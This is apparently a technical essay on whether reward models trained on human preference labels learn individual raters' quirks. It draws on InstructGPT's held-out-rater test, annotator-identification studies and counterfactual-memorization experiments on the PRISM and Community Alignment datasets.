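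The test is good evidence that the improvement was real for people outside the original team, but weak evidence about quirks, because the two models were so unequal. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.73. If InstructGPT had learned a quirk that lowered its score with new raters by 0.2, they would still have preferred it 82% of the time, which is within the margin of error. A comparison between two almost equally good models, one trained with a particular rater's labels and one without them, would be far more sensitive to quirks.

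The new raters agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the original raters, even though the new raters had skipped the screening. They may have judged easier pairs, so unless both teams judged the same pairs, the two rates don't show which team had more varied tastes.

### Agreement between raters is not a ceiling on accuracy

The reward models' 72.4% accuracy on training raters almost equals the 72.6% agreement between those raters. This does not show that the models had reached the limit, because a model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other. When two raters disagree, at least one of them is in the minority, whereas a model can predict the majority's choice every time.

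The reasoning for one rater who judges a pair twice also applies to two different raters. If a randomly chosen rater picks the more popular answer in a pair with probability $m$, two raters agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$, and a model that always predicts the more popular answer is right with probability $m$. The agreement rate is the average of $m^2 + (1-m)^2$ over all pairs, and the ceiling on accuracy is the average of $m$.

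Suppose first that raters are equally divided on every pair. Then

$$m^2 + (1-m)^2 = 0.726 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{1+\sqrt{2(0.726)-1}}{2} = 0.836,$$

and a perfect predictor of the majority would be right 83.6% of the time.

Now suppose instead that raters are unanimous on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, which make up a share $c$ of the total. They agree on all the unanimous pairs and half of the others, so

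$$1 - \frac{c}{2} = 0.726 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = 0.548.$$

The best model would also be right on every unanimous pair and half of the others, which is again 72.6%. These two cases are the extremes. If raters chose at random on 30% of pairs, for instance, and split in the same proportion on each of the remaining 70%, the ceiling would be about 78%.

InstructGPT's reward models may therefore have had room to improve their accuracy at predicting the majority's preferences by anywhere from almost nothing to 11 percentage points. This comparison is approximate, because the agreement rate and the accuracy may have been measured on different pairs, and OpenAI dropped ties when it trained the reward models.

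The 83.6% ceiling applies only to a model that makes the same prediction for every rater. If all the disagreement came from stable differences between people, a model that knew who was choosing could be right every time. If agreement stayed at 72.6%, accuracy well above the ceiling on new pairs would be a sign that a model had recognized its raters. On training pairs, a model could also reach that accuracy by memorizing the pairs. OpenAI's 72.4% is too low to be a sign of either, but it doesn't rule out recognition, because a model can recognize some of its raters and still make enough other mistakes to stay below the ceiling.

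### Why more labels cannot replace more raters

OpenAI kept its team small on purpose, because it is easier to communicate closely with a few people who work full time. The cost is that 40 people are a small sample of future users, however many labels they supply. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derive a bound that separates the number of raters from the number of labels. (The Google DeepMind paper mainly proposes a reward model that adapts to each user.)

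The bound limits the difference between a model's average loss on the collected labels, $\hat L$, and its average loss over the whole population of users, $L$. With $m$ now standing for the number of raters and $n$ for the number of labels from each,

$$|L - \hat L| \;\le\; \frac{1}{3m}\left[\,g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\;\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

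The loss must lie between 0 and 1. Barreto and colleagues cap and rescale the usual training loss, but the formula is easier to read if a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a right one as 0, so that $L$ is the error rate. The other terms are as follows.

- $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. At 95% confidence it is 0.05, which makes $g$ equal to 3.69. Demanding more certainty raises $g$ and loosens the bound.
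- $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss from one pair to the next for the same rater, averaged over raters. It includes occasion noise, but also the fact that some pairs are harder to predict than others. Dividing it by $n$ means that more labels per rater reduce its effect.
- $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss from one rater to the next. More labels per rater leave it unchanged, and only a larger $m$ reduces its effect.

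The structure is the same as in the earlier formula for averaging quirks and noise, but $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the model's performance varies across people, rather than measuring their quirks directly. Two raters with opposite tastes add nothing to it if the model predicts both equally well.

Suppose the model's error rate averages 20% across raters, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Then $V_{\text{between}}$ is 0.01 and $V_{\text{within}}$ is 0.15. A developer who can afford 40,000 labels could divide them among raters in several ways.

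| Raters | Labels from each | $V_{\text{within}}/n + V_{\text{between}}$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.01015 | 0.084 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.0115 | 0.018 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.005 |

For 40 raters, $18gm$ times the variance term is 27.0, and $g^2$ is 13.6. The square root of their sum is 6.37, so the bound is $(3.69 + 6.37)/120 = 0.084$. This means the error rate in the data could differ from the error rate among all users by up to 8.4 percentage points. With 400 raters and the same number of labels, the bound is 1.8 points. If the original 40 raters gave infinitely many labels, the 40-rater bound would fall only from 8.38 to 8.36 points.

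The bound is loose because it has to hold for any distribution of losses with these variances. A normal approximation gives a margin of 3.1 percentage points for 40 raters and 1.1 for 400. Both calculations lead to the same advice. Barreto and colleagues conclude that each label should ideally come from a new rater, though they acknowledge that this may not be feasible.

This version of the bound holds for a fixed model, meaning one the developer chose before collecting the labels. It therefore describes how far to trust a test of a finished reward model, but not how well a reward model will generalize from the raters it trained on. Barreto and colleagues also derive a version for trained models, in which $g$ grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models that training could have produced. For a language model, their general limit on that number is too large for the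 result to give a usable figure, so it can't predict a gap like OpenAI's.

Both versions also assume that the raters are a random sample of the people the model will serve, but OpenAI's raters were not. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi, and about three quarters were under 35.

### Rater-disjoint tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers on personalized reward models often test an ordinary pooled reward model as a baseline, on both training raters and new ones. These tests explicitly use new pairs for both groups, so they avoid the ambiguity in OpenAI's 72.4%.

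*LoRe* (2025) randomly split 1,286 PRISM participants into two equal groups and trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on half of the first group's conversations. It also used OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, with 20 raters for training and 20 new ones. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) followed nearly the same procedure on both datasets. Both papers repeated their experiments with 20 random splits of the raters.

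| Test of an ordinary reward model | Training raters | Accuracy on training raters | Accuracy on new raters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT data | about 32 | 72.4% | 69.6% | 2.8 |
| *LoRe*, PRISM | 643 | 64.0% | 61.0% | 3.0 |
| *LoRe*, Reddit, 100 pairs per rater | 20 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0.0 |
| *LoRe*, Reddit, 150 pairs per rater | 20 | 63.2% | 64.3% | −1.1 |
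| *One Adapts to Any*, PRISM | about 643 | 64.3% | 64.2% | 0.1 |
| *One Adapts to Any*, Reddit, 100 pairs per rater | 20 | 67.8% | 67.8% | 0.0 |
| *One Adapts to Any*, Reddit, 150 pairs per rater | 20 | 68.1% | 68.2% | −0.1 |

The 3.0-point gap that *LoRe* reports on PRISM probably doesn't replicate OpenAI's result. The existing reward model that *LoRe* started from, which had not trained on any of these participants' labels from the experiment, scored 58.8% on the "training" raters and 57.3% on the new ones. Half of the gap therefore existed before training, so the two test sets were not equally difficult. In *One Adapts to Any*, an existing model scored 59.5% on both groups, and the gap after training was close to zero.

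The data may also have been faulty. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, could not reproduce the accuracy reported for the personalized method in *LoRe*. After corresponding with LoRe's developers, they attribute the published figures to a bug in the released data-preparation code. They don't discuss the ordinary model, but it used the same data.

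Eldagla and colleagues ran their own test on 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset with 15,000 participants in five countries. Each of the 200 had judged at least 50 pairs. Their method can also produce a single reward model for the whole population. On new pairs from its training raters, that model was about 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the existing reward model it started from. When they trained it on 140 people and tested it on the other 60, the improvement was 2.9 points, so almost all of the gain carried over to raters it had not been trained on.

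In Raj's rater-disjoint test on PRISM, accuracy on new raters was 64.00%. There is no matching figure for new pairs from the training raters, so the test can't show a gap between the two groups. Raj also reports 68.34% accuracy for a group that includes nearly all of the raters, but on a different set of pairs, some of which the model may have trained on. The 4.3-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much the model learned about individual raters.

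Apart from the doubtful PRISM result in *LoRe*, the recent gaps are close to zero and smaller than OpenAI's. But in these experiments the models had little data from which to learn any one rater's habits. In *LoRe*, each PRISM participant supplied fewer than four training examples on average, and each Reddit rater supplied 100 or 150. InstructGPT's reward-model data had about 33,000 training prompts, or roughly 830 per contractor if the work was evenly divided. Each ranking yielded six to 36 pairs, so each contractor would have supplied about 5,000 to 30,000 pairs.

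OpenAI also trained all six billion parameters of its language model. *LoRe* and Eldagla and colleagues kept the language model fixed and fitted only a simple scoring layer to its internal representation of each answer. Such a layer can learn to penalize caveats, but has much less capacity to learn to penalize them only when the prompt resembles one rater's work. The near-zero gaps are thus good evidence about small scoring layers with limited data per person, but weaker evidence about a fully trained reward model with thousands of labels from each contractor.

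Several things could explain why OpenAI's gap was larger. The 72.4% may include training pairs, or the groups may have worked on different kinds of prompts, so that each model trained on fewer prompts like the left-out group's. The models may also have learned something about individual contractors. Customers wrote most of the InstructGPT prompts, so those prompts held few clues to who would rank the answers. But contractors wrote about a fifth of the prompts in the reward model's training set, and if some of them also ranked answers to their own prompts, the subjects and phrasing could have revealed who was ranking.

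## Experiments in which the model can tell who the rater is

The small gap in OpenAI's test could mean that reward models seldom learn individual habits, or only that these models had too few clues to tell the raters apart. Other experiments give the model more clues to a person's identity. Some include an identifier with the text. In others, the person wrote the text, so the wording may reveal who they are.

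### Three tests on people who wrote the questions

The influential paper *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets for training and testing language understanding. OpenBookQA has 5,457 multiple-choice science questions by 84 writers, CommonsenseQA has 11,096 questions about everyday knowledge by 132 writers, and MNLI has about 400,000 examples by 380 writers. For each MNLI example, a writer read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and a model has to identify which. In all three datasets, a few people wrote a large share of the examples.

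The writers also decided which answers were correct, so their habits could link an answer's wording to its label. If one writer always makes the right answer more detailed than the wrong ones, a model that learns this pattern can answer that writer's science questions without knowing any science.

In the first test, Geva and colleagues trained BERT-base, a small language model Google released in 2018, with and without the writer's identifier at the start of each example.

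| Dataset | Accuracy without identifier | Accuracy with identifier | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% | 0.018 |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% | 0.12 |
| MNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% | 0.0000005 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the identifier had no effect. The improvement on CommonsenseQA could therefore be due to chance, while the improvement on MNLI is small but almost certainly real.

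For the second test, Geva and colleagues removed the identifier and had BERT predict each example's writer from the text, choosing among the dataset's five most prolific writers and "other". They measured performance with F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if the model finds most of a writer's examples and rarely attributes other writers' examples to them. The scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 for CommonsenseQA's top five writers, and 0.8 for OpenBookQA's most prolific writer, who wrote 24% of the questions. MNLI's writers were harder to recognize, with scores below 0.5.

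The third test measured accuracy on examples by writers whose work was missing from the training data. For each dataset, the researchers made five test sets that each came from one prolific writer and five that each came from a group of five less prolific writers. They compared accuracy on each set with accuracy on a random test set of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups, by 12.4 to 23.3 percentage points. Group results were mixed on the other datasets, ranging from 9.5 points lower to 6.5 points higher on CommonsenseQA and from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher on MNLI.

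The 23-point drop comes from a test set with only about 44 questions, so each question is worth more than two points. The exact size of the drop means little, but large drops in all five cases are hard to explain by chance.

### Hard questions or unfamiliar writers

A model might do poorly on a writer's questions because they are hard, not because it wasn't trained on examples from that writer. To test this, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a prolific writer's questions from the test set to the training set, and removed the same number of other training examples to keep the set's size constant. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions should rise if the model had lacked examples from that writer, but change little if the questions were simply hard.

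On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for the top five writers. On MNLI it barely changed, which suggests the differences there came mostly from difficulty. Geva and colleagues think MNLI's size and more even split of work among writers may have made the model less sensitive to any one writer.

In the follow-up, the model initially did 7.7 points better on one CommonsenseQA writer's questions than on the random test set, although it had never seen that person's work. These questions were apparently easy, but accuracy on them still rose after the researchers moved some of them into the training set. The simpler test had hidden this effect, so a small or even reversed gap on new people doesn't show that a model has nothing to learn about them.

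Pair memorization can't explain the increase, because the model's training set didn't contain the questions it was tested on. But the follow-up doesn't show whether the model recognized the writer or changed how it answers everyone's questions. Some people may also have written several questions about the same fact, in which case the moved questions would have taught the model the fact, not the writer's habits.

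### Writing an example and choosing an answer

The main difficulty in applying these results to preference data is that raters often write nothing. A rater's habits then affect the label but not the text that the reward model scores, so the model can identify the rater only from other clues, such as the topic of the prompt if one person labels all the cooking prompts.

The two situations are more alike when raters write their own prompts, as everyone did in PRISM and some contractors did for InstructGPT. In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) measured how much a prompt reveals about its author. They took 20 opening prompts from each of 1,034 users in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Half of the prompts were shorter than about 100 characters. In each round they trained classifiers on 16 prompts from each of about 828 users and tested them on two other prompts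 from each. The best system named the right user for 64.2% of the test prompts, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. A simple classifier that used only words and two-word phrases reached 63.0%.

The simple classifier's accuracy was 38.7% with only five prompts per user. That figure is probably a better guide to PRISM, where participants usually held six conversations.

When Patel and colleagues had software paraphrase the test prompts, the best system's accuracy at identifying the writer fell to 42.9%. That is still hundreds of times better than guessing, so a prompt's subject, which a paraphrase preserves, must also reveal a lot about who wrote it. Patel and colleagues conclude instead that a person's signature lies entirely in the wording. A reward model could use either the wording or the subject to identify a rater.

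The identities in WildChat are also imperfect, because they come from internet addresses. Patel and colleagues argue that this makes recognition harder, since several people can share an address. But it could also make recognition easier, because if addresses change often, the 20 prompts under one address may come from a single afternoon's work on one task.

### A reward model's output layer and a rater's number

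In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that a modern language model can learn individual raters. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict how a particular person would rate a text. They replaced its usual output layer with the kind that reward models use, adapted to choose among ratings. The five tasks were to predict ratings of the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. The safety task had three possible answers, and the others used five-point scales.

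Each model received the text alone, the text with the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), the text with a number identifying the rater, or the text with both. In one version of the experiment, the test set contained new texts but raters who also appeared in the training data, while in the other all the raters were new. The researchers calculated an F1 score for each possible rating and averaged them, so that rare ratings counted as much as common ones. They trained every version 30 times.

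| Information about the rater | Familiar raters, new texts | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline |
| Demographics | Slightly better | About the same |
| Identifier | Much better | About the same |
| Both | About the same as identifier alone | About the same |

The baseline is the text-only score in each column. Predictions were far from perfect even with the identifier, and scores across the experiment ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. A smaller check on two tasks with Mistral 7B, a model from another company, found the same pattern.

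The models didn't need many labels to learn a rater. Each person supplied an average of only about 30 to 35 training labels in four of the tasks, and 244 in the safety task. The test texts were new, so pair memorization can't explain the improvement. The identifier also brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the real one on the texts where raters disagreed most.

The identifier can't help with new raters, because their numbers weren't in the training data. It is more surprising that demographics didn't help either, since models that had learned how age or education affects ratings should have been able to apply that to new raters.

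### When demographics work as a name

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the demographic descriptions had worked mainly by identifying individual raters. In the intimacy task, 16 raters were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree. Only one was a multiracial man aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, so his description identified him as surely as an ID number would.

One study compared raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique with raters who had the most common combinations. Adding demographics improved predictions most for the unique raters and did not consistently improve them for the others. This is what one would expect if the model were learning individual raters' preferences.

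This isn't conclusive, however, because people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their judgments more strongly, as Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge. The test on new raters can't settle the question either, because a profile that only one person has can't appear in both the training and test sets.

An earlier experiment, using a different method, similarly suggests that demographics add little once a model has a person's own labels. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict which online comments each of 5,002 people would call toxic, with a separate output layer for each person. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. None of these significantly improved the predictions, and neither did layers shared by random groups. For women,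 the F1 score (on a scale to 100) was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with gender layers and 62.41 with random groups.

Models may also have little to learn from raters' demographics. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* estimates that demographics explain about 8% of the variance in people's judgments of sexism in tweets, and finds that the tweet itself matters far more.

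A demographic description can't identify an individual rater to a model that has never trained on the raters' labels. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open-weight models this way on the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness tasks. They put a demographic profile in the prompt and compared the model's ratings with those of real people who fit the profile. The profile tended to bring the ratings closer to those of majority groups, but moved them further from those of the minority groups it described. The effect was strongest for offensiveness.

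### Results that point the other way

Other researchers have found that knowing a rater's demographics improves a model's predictions, while knowing the rater's identifier does not. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) used the same collection of toxicity ratings as *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, but gave the model information about the rater as text. The model predicted how offensive the rater would find a comment, on a scale from 0 to 4.

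| Information about the rater | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Identifier | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Demographics, survey answers and identifier | 0.74 |

The survey asked, for example, whether the person had been a target of toxic content and whether they thought such content was a problem. Fewer than 9% of the combinations of demographics and survey answers fit more than one person. The dataset had no identifiers, so the researchers created them by numbering these combinations. The identifiers and the descriptions therefore picked out exactly the same people, but only the descriptions improved the predictions.

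Fleisig and colleagues suggest that language models make better use of descriptive text than of arbitrary codes. Each person had also labeled only 20 comments, which gives a model little data for learning what that person's number stands for. A description shares words with the descriptions of similar people, so the model can learn from their labels as well. If the model improved this way, it learned something about groups. But it may instead have used the descriptions to identify individual raters, which it found easier than using numbers. Only a test on new raters could show which explanation is right.

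*Learning Who Disagrees* (2026) also reports that modeling demographics helps, this time in predicting how much raters will disagree about an item. On DICES, the source of Orlikowski and colleagues' safety task, predicted and actual disagreement had a correlation of 0.75, and race and age were the most influential attributes. Here, too, a demographic profile could have identified an individual rater, unless the test raters were absent from the training data.

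The form of the identifier also matters. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added the identifier to the text, as Geva and colleagues had done, and BERT-base usually got worse. On a dataset of sentiment ratings, its accuracy fell from 47.1% to 39.2%. Orlikowski and colleagues later took their sentiment task from the same dataset, and putting a number in the text helped Llama 3 8B. This is probably because Llama 3 8B is much larger than BERT-base and because they tuned the learning rate for each type of input.

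### Harsh scoring is not a preference

Another reason these results may not carry over to preference pairs is that most of the tasks use ratings. An identifier can help a model predict ratings by letting it learn that someone scores everything a point higher than other people, but this habit has no effect on a choice between two answers.

Two of Deng and colleagues' methods make it possible to estimate how much of the gain comes from scoring habits, though the study wasn't designed to measure this. One gives the model a learned list of numbers for each rater, which can represent any habit. With the other, the model receives only how often the rater used each label in the training data, not which texts received which label. On the sentiment ratings, the first method raised BERT-base's accuracy from 47.1% to 60.2%. The second raised it to 62.9%, so information about how people used the scale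 was enough to produce the entire improvement.

Deng and colleagues also included a task much closer to preference data. In a humor dataset, 1,059 people saw pairs of short texts and chose the funnier one or called a tie. Each person made 133 judgments on average.

| Information about the rater | Accuracy, familiar raters | Accuracy, new raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Learned numbers for each rater | 58.2% | 53.5% |
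| Frequency of each label | 56.7% | 53.2% |

A model can evidently learn something about individuals from their choices between two texts, and its predictions don't improve for people it hasn't seen. But more than half of the 3.9-point improvement can come from knowing only how often someone calls a tie or picks the first text. A standard reward model can't use either habit, since it scores each answer separately and usually trains without ties. That leaves about 1.4 points for preferences about the texts themselves, such as a taste for puns. This estimate is rough because the two kinds of information may overlap, and people's tastes in jokes may be stronger or weaker than their tastes in chatbot answers.

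### From a named rater to an unnamed one

Orlikowski and colleagues' model learned raters' quirks from only about 30 labels per person, but it received the rater's number with every text. An ordinary reward model has a similar output layer but doesn't receive that number, so the experiment doesn't show that reward models learn their raters' quirks. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual preference model assumes that all raters share a single underlying way of judging.

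The argument therefore also depends on the premise that the ordinary input reveals who labeled a pair and that training leads the model to use this information. Without that premise, the experiment supports nearly the opposite conclusion. Several people rated each text, and the text contained little or no information about who gave which rating. The text-only model had to make the same prediction for all of them, as an ordinary reward model would. Its lower score shows how much a model fails to learn about individual raters when its input doesn't identify them.

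A model could plausibly identify raters who write their own prompts, since *PromptPrint* and Geva and colleagues' second test both show that people's writing can identify them. There is less support for the idea that a reward model learns to do this, because in both cases the researchers trained a model specifically to name the writer. A reward model is trained only to predict choices, so training encourages it to recognize people only if that improves its predictions.

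Identifying the rater may improve a model's predictions very little. Suppose 50 raters each label an equal share of the pairs in which one answer has a caveat. One of them chooses that answer 40% of the time, and the other 49 choose it 73% of the time. If the model can't identify the rater, its best prediction is 72%, and its average loss is 0.590. If it could always identify the rater, the loss would fall by less than 1%, to 0.585. Quirks in the other raters would add to the benefit, but the model would have to learn each one separately.

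Partial recognition also has a limited effect. If the prompt makes it likely with probability $q$ that the caveat-hater is the one choosing, the best prediction is

$$P(A) = 0.73 - 0.33\,q .$$

At $q = 0.64$ this is 52%, so the model would still slightly favor the answer with the caveat. It would predict the caveat-hater's usual choice only when $q$ exceeds 0.70.

Geva and colleagues' first test gives some indirect evidence about whether models use such clues without being told to. Adding the writer's identifier helps only if the model hasn't already learned the same thing from the text. On OpenBookQA, a model trained to recognize writers could identify the most prolific one, yet adding the identifier still raised accuracy by 4.2 points. Ordinary training had apparently left some of the information about writers unused, though the improvement may have come from less prolific writers whom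 the model couldn't recognize. On CommonsenseQA, where the most prolific writers were easy to recognize and familiarity with them clearly helped, the identifier added little, perhaps because the model was already recognizing them.

A similar comparison could test whether reward models recognize raters by how they word their prompts. Raj's method for correcting a reward model's scores for each rater relies on stable identifiers, so it can't show what a model would infer without them. Researchers could train two reward models, one with identifiers and one without, on pairs whose raters wrote the prompts, then repeat the experiment after paraphrasing all the prompts with software. If identifiers improved predictions for familiar raters only with the paraphrased prompts, the model without identifiers had probably been recognizing people by their original wording.

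## What reward models memorize in two datasets with known raters

In July 2026, Verhoeven and colleagues repeatedly trained a reward model on two datasets that record who made each choice. They left out different raters each time to see which choices the model could predict only when it had trained on the person who made them. OpenAI's test for InstructGPT gave one average over all pairs, but this study scores each pair separately, so we can ask which pairs a model had to memorize and whether that depended on the rater.

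### Where the measure comes from

The score, counterfactual memorization, goes back to Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019, in print 2020). Its average over a dataset is expected to equal the gap between accuracy on training examples and on new ones.

Feldman also argued that memorization can be useful. Many datasets have a long tail of rare cases, some of which occur only once. The training data doesn't show whether such a case is an anomaly or the only example of a type that will turn up again, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize both. The same could be true of preferences. A single label against a caveat may be a misclick, or it may be the only example of a preference that a few percent of users share.

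Applying the definition literally requires training new models for every example left out. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated that this would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. They instead trained each model on a random part of the data, so that every run counts toward every example's score, as a run either with or without that example. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of two smaller image collections.

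Researchers who study language have used fewer models. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* used 400 per dataset. Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), in *Memorisation Cartography*, used 40 translation models per language pair. They plotted every sentence on a map, with the performance of models trained on that sentence on one axis and the performance of models not trained on it on the other. Verhoeven and colleagues drew the same kind of map for preference pairs.

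### The two datasets

One of the datasets is PRISM, whose raters wrote their own prompts and scored answers from 21 models. Verhoeven and colleagues turned the scores into 57,900 preference pairs from about 1,400 raters, an average of about 41 pairs per rater.

The other dataset is Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The team, mostly at Meta, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. (The 15,000 participants sometimes associated with the dataset took part in a separate survey.) The median rater made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. The team told raters to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company might value, which leaves more room for quirks than InstructGPT's detailed instructions did.

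The answers in Community Alignment also give raters more opportunity to reveal their quirks. A rater who wants a religious answer can't show this when choosing among four secular ones. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers to everyday prompts from each of 21 models, and on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. For their dataset, they therefore instructed one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to write several answers at once that represented diverse values. In their tests, this method raised that share to 60%.

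Verhoeven and colleagues used only the English-language part of a demographically balanced subset, with about 770 raters from India and the United States. Each time, a rater picked one of four answers, so each choice gives three pairs. The data has 137,000 pairs in total, or about 178 per rater.

### Twenty-five training runs

For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues made 25 training sets, each leaving out about a fifth of the raters. Every rater's pairs were present in 20 sets and absent from five. If two raters with similar tastes were always left out together, they couldn't have told whose absence had made the difference, so they searched for an arrangement in which no two raters were left out together more than three times.

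Each run started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The researchers first trained it for one pass to imitate the chosen answers, then for three passes as a reward model. Every pair then received three scores:

- *Training memorization* is the average probability that the 20 models trained on the pair give to the rater's actual choice.
- *Testing generalization* is the same average for the five models that did not train on the pair.
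- *Counterfactual memorization* is the first average minus the second.

Suppose a rater rejected an answer because of its caveat. The 20 models that trained on this pair give the rater's choice an average probability of 0.90, and the other five give it 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45, which average 0.30. Counterfactual memorization is the difference, 0.60. Training on this rater has moved the chosen answer's score from about 0.85 below the rejected answer's to about 2.20 above it.

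With only five models in the second group, a single unusual run matters. If the last of them had given 0.80 instead of 0.45, their average would be 0.37 and counterfactual memorization 0.53. More generally, if a model's probability for a pair varies from run to run with standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the difference is

$$s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{5}} = 0.5\,s .$$

In Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet experiment, where about 1,400 models trained on each picture and 600 did not, the error is $0.05\,s$. Still, 25 runs may be enough. When Dankers and colleagues split their 40 models into two sets of 20, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.94, even though each set had an error of about $0.45\,s$. But preference labels are harder to predict than translations, so the scores here could be less reliable. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of testing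 generalization may vary a lot.

On both maps, most pairs lie in the corner where both averages are high, so the models could predict these choices without training on the rater. Pairs with high counterfactual memorization are rare.

The models probably memorized more than an ordinary reward model would, because the researchers trained them for three passes over the data and developers usually stop after about one. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* found that memorization grew with every additional pass. Validation accuracy was highest after the first pass, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment, and fell to 63% and 69% after the third. The researchers kept training past the first pass to study memorization.

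### Which pairs need memorizing

To find out what the memorized pairs have in common, Verhoeven and colleagues described each pair by how its two answers differ in features such as length, politeness, emotional tone and compliance with the request. They added what the datasets record about the rater and the conversation. They then trained a small neural network to predict the three scores from all of this information.

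| Share of variance explained | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Training memorization | 56% | 63% |
| Testing generalization | 52% | 38% |
| Counterfactual memorization | 39% | 33% |

A method called SHAP divides each of the network's predictions into contributions from individual features, which add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. The next table shows each group's average absolute contribution to predicted counterfactual memorization.

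| Group of features | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each answer | 0.45 | (one model) |
| Strength of the preference | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusals, disclaimers and similar | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Emotional tone | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Traits of the rater | 0.06 | 0.19 |

In PRISM, the strength of a preference is the difference between the rater's scores for the two answers. Models that had trained on a choice predicted it more confidently the larger this difference was. Without training on that choice, their predictions hardly changed with the difference, except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation of memory because they think a good reward model would handle clear cases with general rules and memorize only close or controversial ones.

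For PRISM, the training procedure explains at least part of this result. The researchers had built the rater's stated margin into the loss, which for a score gap $g$ becomes

$$-\log \sigma(g - m),$$

where $m$ rises from 0 for the weakest quarter of preferences to 1 for the strongest. (The paper prints the formula with a plus sign, which would do the opposite, but the method it follows, from Meta's Llama 2, subtracts the margin.) If the best-fitting gap for a pair would otherwise be 1, a margin of 1 raises it to 2, and the predicted probability from 73% to 88%. The loss therefore pushed the models toward extra confidence on exactly these pairs. The margins also depend partly on how people use the slider. *PEARL (2026)* reports that the average scores of PRISM's raters vary with a standard deviation of 11.5 points. People who differ this much in where they place answers on the scale may also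 differ in how far apart they place them.

Community Alignment doesn't record how strongly a rater preferred an answer, and the loss used to train on it had no margin. The researchers estimated strength from how much raters agreed when they judged the same answers. But if seven of ten raters prefer A to B, a reward model fits their choices best by giving A a probability of 70%, so training memorization is 0.7 for the seven and 0.3 for the other three. If all ten prefer A, training memorization can approach 1 for all of them. Some of the link between agreement and memorization therefore follows from arithmetic and doesn't show that the model favors easy pairs.

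### Authorship and length as shortcuts

The strongest predictor in PRISM was which model had written each answer. The reward models weren't given the names of these models, but they evidently picked up their styles, and they ranked the 21 models much as the raters did (rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85). When a usually popular model lost a comparison, reward models that had trained on that rater did moderately worse, while those that hadn't did much worse. The reward models had learned which models people usually like and memorized the exceptions among the raters they trained on.

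Verhoeven and colleagues treat authorship as an artifact of how the dataset was made, but it's also a clue to quality. In the pair about South Africa's president, a reward model that favors GPT-4's style will rank the answers correctly, though for a poor reason. The shortcut does harm when a weak answer imitates that style, or when all the answers come from one model, as they do when a developer trains a single chatbot.

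The reward models had also learned that longer and more complex answers usually win, and they applied this rule more strongly to raters they hadn't trained on. When the shorter answer had won, the models predicted the result badly if they hadn't trained on that rater and much better if they had, so these pairs have high counterfactual memorization. Refusals followed the same pattern in PRISM. The models predicted that the answer that complied with the request would win, and they had to memorize the cases where it lost.

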